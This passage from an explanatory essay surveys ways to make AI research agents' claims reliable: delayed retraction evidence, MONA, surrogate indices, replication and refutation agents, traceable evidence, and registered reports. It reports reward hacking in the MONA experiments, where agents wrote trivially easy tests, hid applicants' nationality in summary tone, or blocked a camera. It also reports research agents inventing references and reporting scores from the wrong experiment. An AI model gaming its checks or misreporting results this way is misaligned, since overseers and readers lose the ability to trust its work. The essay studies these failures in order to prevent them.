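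Older papers that collapsed recently would provide longer lags, but the model's training text may include criticism of them. Training text that ends in 2024, for example, would predate *Scientific Reports*' retraction of its paper on the ancient city of Tall el-Hammam, but it could include the errors that the journal made public in 2022, after the original reviewers had finished. Training a model only on text from before 2015 would avoid this problem. However, the developer would have to build the model from scratch, and it would have less information about modern methods.

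The outcomes also have to be informative. The ten publishers described earlier retracted about one paper in 925, so a model that gave every paper a 0.1% chance of retraction would have a nearly perfect Brier score without being able to tell good papers from bad. Replication results are more informative, but SCORE tested only 274 claims, and a developer who wanted thousands would have to pay for more replications.

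Even a modest improvement could be valuable, since the forecasts in SCORE were only weakly correlated with the results. But learning to recognise fragile claims doesn't necessarily stop a model from making them, so the developer would still have to use the trained judge's scores to train the research agent.

### Scientists with longer to prove themselves

The closest thing to a natural experiment on people comes from American biomedical research. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, typically appointed scientists for five years and renewed them at least once. It let them change direction freely and was lenient at the first review. The standard grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) typically lasted three to five years, paid for a specified project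 and was hard to renew after a failure.

The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. The comparison scientists had won prestigious early-career prizes but depended on other grants, mainly from the NIH. The economists compared how each group's output changed over time, adjusting for differences such as earlier successful papers and funding.

HHMI scientists produced 39% more papers than the comparison suggested they otherwise would have. The increase was 55% for papers among the 5% most cited and 97% for those among the top 1%. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their work from before the appointment. Their research moved to newer topics that overlapped less with their earlier work.

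For about three years after the appointment, the two groups published at similar rates, and HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five. Anyone who had evaluated the programme after three years would probably have concluded that it had no effect.

Azoulay and colleagues found that a scientist's achievements had little effect on the chance of renewal at HHMI's lenient first review but a clear effect at the second. HHMI also gave its scientists generous support while they waited, so its program differs from one that only rewards results that last.

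HHMI may have picked people who were about to do their best work anyway, and the adjustments can't rule this out. It also gave them a lot of money, and they did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. The larger limitation is that the study measured citations, not whether findings held up. It is good evidence that longer terms encourage people to try bolder ideas, but not that their claims were more reliable, and bolder ideas may well fail more often.

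The scientists also knew in advance that they had time, whereas a research agent in ordinary training may not look ahead at all.

### Models are replaced before the evidence arrives

Leading models are now replaced within months. Anthropic's two studies of automated researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 in April 2026 and Claude Opus 4.8 in August, and the agents in *Into the Unknown* included the newer Claude Fable 5. But the median time to retraction is more than a year at eight of the ten publishers, and at seven of them, fewer than a quarter of retractions came within eight months.

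Most late evidence would therefore be about a model the developer had already replaced. The developer could still use it to train the next model, for instance by editing old rewards, or to improve the judge. But the new model may make different mistakes. If Opus 4.6's claims collapsed because it reported lucky runs, knowing that would help little with a successor that averages its runs but misreads the literature.

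The wait also makes it hard to choose between training methods. A developer comparing two methods needs an answer before the next training run, so even a perfectly accurate five-year score would come too late.

### The safety cost of a long horizon

Even if evidence arrived faster, training an agent on distant outcomes would have a safety drawback. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, studies multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets an undeserved reward through a strategy that requires at least two steps. For example, a research agent might choose a weak test for its claim and then report that the claim passed.

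Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such strategies because it credits each step with the rewards that follow. At step i, the agent learns to maximise the expected value of:

r(i) + r(i+1) + … + r(T)

Here r is the reward at each step and T is the last step. Discounting may give later rewards less weight. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, cuts off the later rewards and replaces them with an overseer's forecast. The agent learns to maximise only:

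r(i) + a(i)

The approval, a(i), is the overseer's estimate of how useful this step will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to take steps that help later, but only if the overseer can see why they should help. If the agent chooses a weak test and the claim passes, the pass no longer adds to the reward for that choice.

Farquhar and colleagues tried this in three settings:

- **Writing tests and code.** A Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A judge scored whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were very easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. The MONA model had a lower measured reward and wrote better programs.
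- **Loan decisions.** A model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from its own summary. In this invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model did not, and it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.
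- **Blocking a camera.** In a simple grid game, an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw the box go in. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera and push in a second box for more reward.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked the released results for one version of the camera game. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

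The test-writing experiment is the closest to research, since an agent that helps design the check on its own claim has the same incentive to cheat. But all three settings were built to make multi-step cheating possible, and in the first, the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training could improve it. The results show that MONA can remove this incentive, but they don't measure how often it would arise in a real laboratory.

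MONA can also reduce performance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA probably wouldn't learn such a move, because the overseer wouldn't have approved it. In science, an overseer might similarly reject the first steps toward an unfamiliar but correct theory. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, where they think people can still detect and correct most reward hacking.

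MONA also does not stop single-step hacks. An agent could still earn approval for writing one persuasive but unsupported sentence, so MONA needs a strong verifier for each step.

In the experiments, cheating returned when approval depended on outcomes. In the loan task, the researchers let a frozen copy of a model finish each decision and used the result as the approval. The agent learned to signal the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen model acted on it. Farquhar and colleagues also warn against feedback based on hindsight, including the simulated outcomes in the shop experiment. Rewarding an agent for claims that still stand after five years would create the same problem.

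As with correcting the judge, it is safer to use late evidence to train the overseer on old claims. Farquhar and colleagues say that an overseer could also consult a prediction market or commission a research project. But an overseer that forecasts well might correctly predict that a hack will succeed and give it high approval, so the developer should ask it whether a claim would survive a good test rather than whether anyone will retract it.

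Heath tried replacing the perfect overseer in the camera game with a learned one. Heath observed no cheating with the best version, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. The agent was trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, so the low rate may be due to too little training rather than a bad overseer. It is still unknown whether a learned overseer can be both safe and useful.

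### Predicting the long-term outcome from early measures

An overseer has to turn early signs into a forecast, and economists have a formal method for this. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term measures to estimate the long-term effect of a treatment, such as a job training programme. The method needs past data that include both the early measures and the long-term outcome. It also needs data from a new experiment that include the early measures and who received the treatment, but not the long-term outcome, which hasn't happened yet.

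The surrogate index is the average outcome in the past data for people with the same early measures and background:

index(s, x) = average of Y when S = s and X = x

Y is the long-term outcome, S the early measures and X the background. The estimated effect of the treatment is then:

average index with the treatment − average index without it

The main assumption is that the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the early measures. Two people with the same background and early measures should therefore do equally well later, whether or not they received the treatment. The method also assumes that treatment was effectively random among people with the same background, and that the link between early measures and outcomes is the same in both datasets.

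Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training experiment in California. They set aside the long-term results from the Riverside site and estimated the link between early and late outcomes at three other sites. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's average effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the long-term data.

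For research agents, the treatment could be a new training method, and the outcome could be whether a claim lasts five years. Suppose that, in the past, 80% of claims that passed a rerun on fresh data lasted five years, compared with 30% of those that failed. If the old agent's claims pass the rerun half the time, its index is 0.55. If the new training raises the pass rate to 70%, the index rises to 0.65, and the developer can estimate a gain of 10 percentage points without waiting five years.

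But the new training may have taught the agent to pass the rerun without making its claims more reliable. If only 65% of its passing claims last, the true share is 0.70 × 0.65 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.545, so the apparent gain disappears, although the index is still 0.65. Nobody can test the assumption from the early data alone, and it is most likely to fail when the developer uses the early measures as the reward, because the agent then has a reason to improve them by any route.

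Past data can also exaggerate how much rerunning an experiment matters, because careful teams may both rerun their experiments more often and choose better questions. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how this kind of confounding leads to overestimates, and how a change can improve every early measure while making the long-term outcome worse.

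Online companies have the most practice with this problem. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that short-term and long-term effects rarely point in opposite directions. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months 95% of the time.

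The exceptions included changes to content quality, the case most like research. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some of the signals it used to rank down clickbait and other poor content. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. A developer that rewarded eye-catching claims might see the same pattern, with early interest followed by a loss of trust.

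The choice of early measure also matters. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), choosing whom to target by revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing approach, while a surrogate index gave estimates that matched the effect on 18-month revenue. Still, Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment for building or checking such an index.

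A developer can therefore use a surrogate index to detect early that an agent's claims resemble those that collapsed in the past. The resemblance may not predict collapse as well for a new agent, and the developer can find out only by waiting to see which claims collapse. The developer could follow a random sample of each model's claims for several years and correct the index as the results come in.

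### Replication as a trained task

Replication would be one of the most useful early measures if it took little enough time and compute to run on every claim. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called Faraday to replicate computational papers. They created 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers on machine learning and its scientific uses, removing one results figure for each task. The agent had an hour and part of one graphics chip to reproduce the missing figure, usually by running a smaller version of the experiment.

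Faraday is a fairly small model that directs a larger one, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which writes the code. Another copy of GPT-5.5 compared each result with the original figure, inspected the code and records, and scored the attempt on five criteria, including whether the agent had really run the experiment and behaved honestly.

According to this judge, Faraday beat both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 73% of the machine learning tasks, which it had seen in training, and on 60% of the 68 held-out tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. Based on the records, Faraday's advantage seems to have come partly from better scientific habits. In one task, training a network to produce a regular rhythm failed at first. The coding model tried to set the network's values by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network.

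The judge is a weak point. On tasks chosen because two versions of the judge disagreed, its rankings had a correlation of only 0.19 with those of human experts, which means the judge and an expert would put about 60% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by guessing. The experts did not agree much with each other either (0.30, or 65% of pairs). In a separate study, experts preferred Faraday's work in 29 of 41 cases, but the team had picked cases in which the judge had already rated Faraday's work much better.

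Faraday also learned from tasks in which the published figure counted as the right answer. Two of the five criteria rewarded it for matching the figure and supporting the paper's claim. If a paper were wrong, an honest attempt could score lower than one that found a way to agree with it. Before using such an agent to check new claims, a developer would need to train it on some papers known to be wrong and reward it for finding that their claims fail.

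A replication agent of this kind could catch results that depend on a lucky run, code that doesn't do what the paper describes, and missing details that nobody could guess. It can only test claims against the data and computer simulations it has. For example, it can repeat the analysis of a drug trial in an hour, but only a new trial can show whether the drug works in other patients.

### Experiments designed to refute a claim

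A replication repeats what the original researcher did, including any poor choices. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) argue that agents should instead look for ways a claim could fail. Agents have made it very easy to produce plausible analyses, and therefore easy to attack them too. Fa and Culjak propose that any claim based on existing data should come with the best available attempt to refute it.

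In a demonstration of the danger, two agents analyzed the same American health survey. One had to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no link. Both had to use methods that an expert could defend, and both succeeded. The first agent estimated that an extra 10 units of vitamin D went with a depression score 0.045 points lower (p = 0.0006). The second found no significant link (p = 0.855).

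The results conflict less than they seem to. Converted to the same 10 units, the second agent's estimate was +0.005, with a 95% interval from −0.050 to +0.060. The first agent's estimate falls inside that interval, so the second analysis was too imprecise to rule it out. Both are also compatible with an effect too small to matter on a scale from 0 to 27. But a reader who saw only one of the two reports could easily get the wrong impression.

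An agent that keeps testing a claim will eventually find apparent evidence for it by chance, so the statistics must account for repeated tests. Fa and Culjak describe POPPER, a system that runs a series of tests and converts each result into an e-value. If the claimed effect doesn't exist, each e-value averages no more than 1, and the running product of the e-values has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The agent can therefore stop as soon as the product reaches 20 without raising the rate of false alarms above 5%. In one comparison, POPPER validated hypotheses about as well as specialists with doctorates and took much less time.

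Trying to refute a claim can reveal that it depends on one choice of method, or that a factor the researchers ignored could explain the result. The vitamin D experiment also shows a risk, since an agent told to find no effect found none. A developer that rewarded an agent for every refutation would teach it to find fault with sound claims. The developer would have to reward only refutations that hold up, which again raises the question of when to score them.

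A separate agent should design the tests, because an agent testing its own claim could choose easy ones, as the model in the MONA experiment did.

POPPER works only with existing databases, and Fa and Culjak stress that more analysis of the same data can't replace an experiment. If everyone in a survey shares a hidden bias, every test on that survey's data will have the same bias. Exposing it takes new measurements, which in biology may mean months of work.

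### Evidence that a reader can trace

It helps to know what a claim is based on before trying to refute it. *ScientistOne*, a study from Google (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), proposes linking every claim in a paper to its source. A number should link to a line in an experiment's log, a description of a method to the code, and a citation to a real publication that supports the claim.

They audited 15 papers from each of five research agents, including their own, ScientistOne. All the agents worked on the same five problems in computer systems. The audit reran the submitted code, looked up every reference and compared the described method with the code:

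| Agent | Scores that could be reproduced | Invented references | Methods that matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

In four of its seven failures on the first measure, AI Scientist-v2 submitted code from one experiment but reported the score from another. In one paper, it reported 25.39, but the submitted program scored 22.79. This error, like the misplaced numbers in *Into the Unknown*, can be detected only by linking each claim to the right experiment.

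ScientistOne did better largely because it built these links while it worked. It took its references from a database instead of from memory. As it drafted a paper, it tagged each factual claim with a source, and a separate program checked the claim against that source and removed whatever the source didn't support. *EviGraph* (2026) reports a similar benefit from checking and repairing the chain of evidence during the research.

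The comparison somewhat favours ScientistOne, because the same team designed the agent and the audit. AI Scientist-v2 was also poorly suited to the tasks, and Meng and colleagues advise against comparing its score for matching methods with the others. But these problems do not easily explain the differences in invented references.

Checks of this kind take little time, so a developer could apply them before giving any reward. They catch made-up sources, numbers from the wrong experiment and methods that the agent never used. They are worse at catching exaggeration. ScientistOne's rejected papers included vague boasts such as "near-optimal", which its checker could not compare with a number. In one paper, ScientistOne also described a system guided by a language model, although the code was a fixed set of rules.

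A traceable claim can still be wrong. The chain of records shows that the number in the paper came from the experiment, but not that the experiment measured the right thing or that the result will hold elsewhere. If the claim later collapses, investigators can use the records to see which step failed and which other claims depend on it.

### Accepting a study before its result

All these checks start after someone has made a claim. With a registered report, reviewers assess the question and planned methods before the researchers collect their data. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan.

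Once the journal has accepted the plan, extra positive results earn no extra credit, which removes much of the quick method's advantage in the worked example. Like MONA's overseer, the reviewers judge whether a step is worth taking without seeing how it turns out.

Registered reports also stop researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing which one works. Suppose an agent runs forty independent tests of effects that don't exist, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95^40, or 87%. If the agent had to name one test in advance, the chance would be 5%.

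A well-planned study can still produce a false result. Even if the careful lab in Smaldino and McElreath's model registered every study, 36% of its positive findings would be false, because most of the hypotheses it tests are false. Identifying the false findings would take replications with new data.

An agent can also evade the rule more easily than a person can. If the data are already public, an agent can run thousands of analyses in an afternoon, pick the best and submit it as a plan. A journal or developer could prevent this by accepting the plan before giving the agent access to the data, or by requiring data that nobody has collected yet. New data give stronger protection, but the agent has to wait for them.
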